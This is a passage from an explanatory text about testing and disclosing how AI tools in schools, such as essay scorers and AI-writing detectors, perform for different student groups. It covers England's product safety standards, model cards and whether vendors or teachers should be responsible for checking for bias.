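England's Department for Education has taken a narrower approach, publishing safety expectations for generative AI products in schools in January 2025 and later turning them into product safety standards. The standards are mainly for developers and suppliers, and cover areas such as harmful content, monitoring, security and privacy. Under the standards, suppliers should test a product with a diverse and realistic range of users, and test new versions before release.

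The standards are guidance, not legislation, and they don't cover most of the classifiers in the earlier sections, which do not generate text or images. The supplier of a chatbot that marks essays is expected to know whether it works safely for different users, and the school has to decide whether to use it. A teacher can ask for evidence that a product meets the standards, but has no right under them to error rates for each group of students. The advice to retest new versions is still useful because companies often update their chatbots.

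### Model cards and what vendors disclose

A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and others proposed the format in a 2019 paper. They recommended reporting results separately for relevant groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, reports the program's errors by age and gender.

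The table shows part of a hypothetical card for an essay scorer.

| Entry | What the card states | How a teacher could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Feedback on argumentative essays, grades 6 to 8 | Avoid using it for poems or final grades |
| Training data | 12,000 essays from three states, 2019–2022 | Ask whether local assignments are similar |
| Agreement with raters | QWK of 0.74 for native speakers, 0.61 for English learners | Check learners' marks more often |
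| Not tested | Students in the country for less than a year | Mark their essays without the tool |
| Version | 3.2, tested in May 2026 | Ask for new results after an update |

A card like this would help a teacher answer many questions about data that they could not answer alone, but its usefulness depends on the tests behind it. The QWK figures do not show whether the scorer marks learners too high or too low, and a teacher with no training in statistics might not understand them. The average difference between the scorer's marks and human marks in each group would be easier to use.

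Some education vendors do publish results by group, as Turnitin, Pangram and Amira Learning have for students whose first language is not English. But each company chose the groups and either ran the test or took part in it. Similar tests may take longer to appear for groups whose treatment has attracted less public criticism, such as autistic students. The researchers who built the KIRA reading screener still considered commercial makers' disclosures inadequate.

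Public agencies can be just as selective about what they disclose. Wisconsin's leaflet on its dropout predictions, for example, did not mention race. A model card listing the inputs and each group's false positive rate would have shown counsellors that the predictions used race and that false alarm rates differed between groups.

### Who should carry the duty

One argument for putting the duty on vendors is that it would save time. Checking an essay scorer on 140 essays from each of two groups, as in the earlier example, would take about 47 hours of marking. If a thousand schools each did this, they would spend about 47,000 hours, while a vendor could run one test and send everyone the results. The vendor also has the training data and can fix the model, whereas a teacher can only work around its errors.

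Districts can refuse to sign a contract until a vendor supplies results by group, and they can combine records from many classes. Teachers often have no say in the purchase, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for a fault they had neither the data to find nor the power to correct.

Against this, no central test covers every class. Suppose an AI-writing detector wrongly flags 1% of essays by established English learners and 20% of those by new arrivals. If new arrivals make up 5% of the learners in the vendor's test, the published false positive rate for all learners is

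0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 2%

In a school where new arrivals make up 80% of the learners, it is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 20% ≈ 16%

The vendor tested English learners and reported the result honestly, but the school's rate is eight times the rate the vendor reported. Splitting English learners into smaller groups would help only up to a point. Ten first languages, three lengths of stay and four age bands make 120 combinations, and 140 essays for each would total 16,800. A large vendor could collect that many, but it would struggle to find enough writers for the rarest combinations. It also could not test for a change that had not yet happened, such as a new curriculum or cancelled buses.

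This objection shows that a vendor needs local knowledge, but not that a teacher should run the test on one small class. It is more realistic to ask teachers to report outputs that look wrong and facts the vendor could not know, such as the arrival of many new students. The district can then ask the vendor for results on similar students, organise a trial across schools or suspend the tool for that group.

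A small district may have no statistician and too few students in any group for a trial, so it would depend on a state agency or other districts. These bodies do not always act on what they find. Wisconsin's education department kept its dropout system running for about two years after finding the gap in false alarms, so a duty to test would have changed little there. A duty to publish the results would at least have let schools decide how far to trust a flag.
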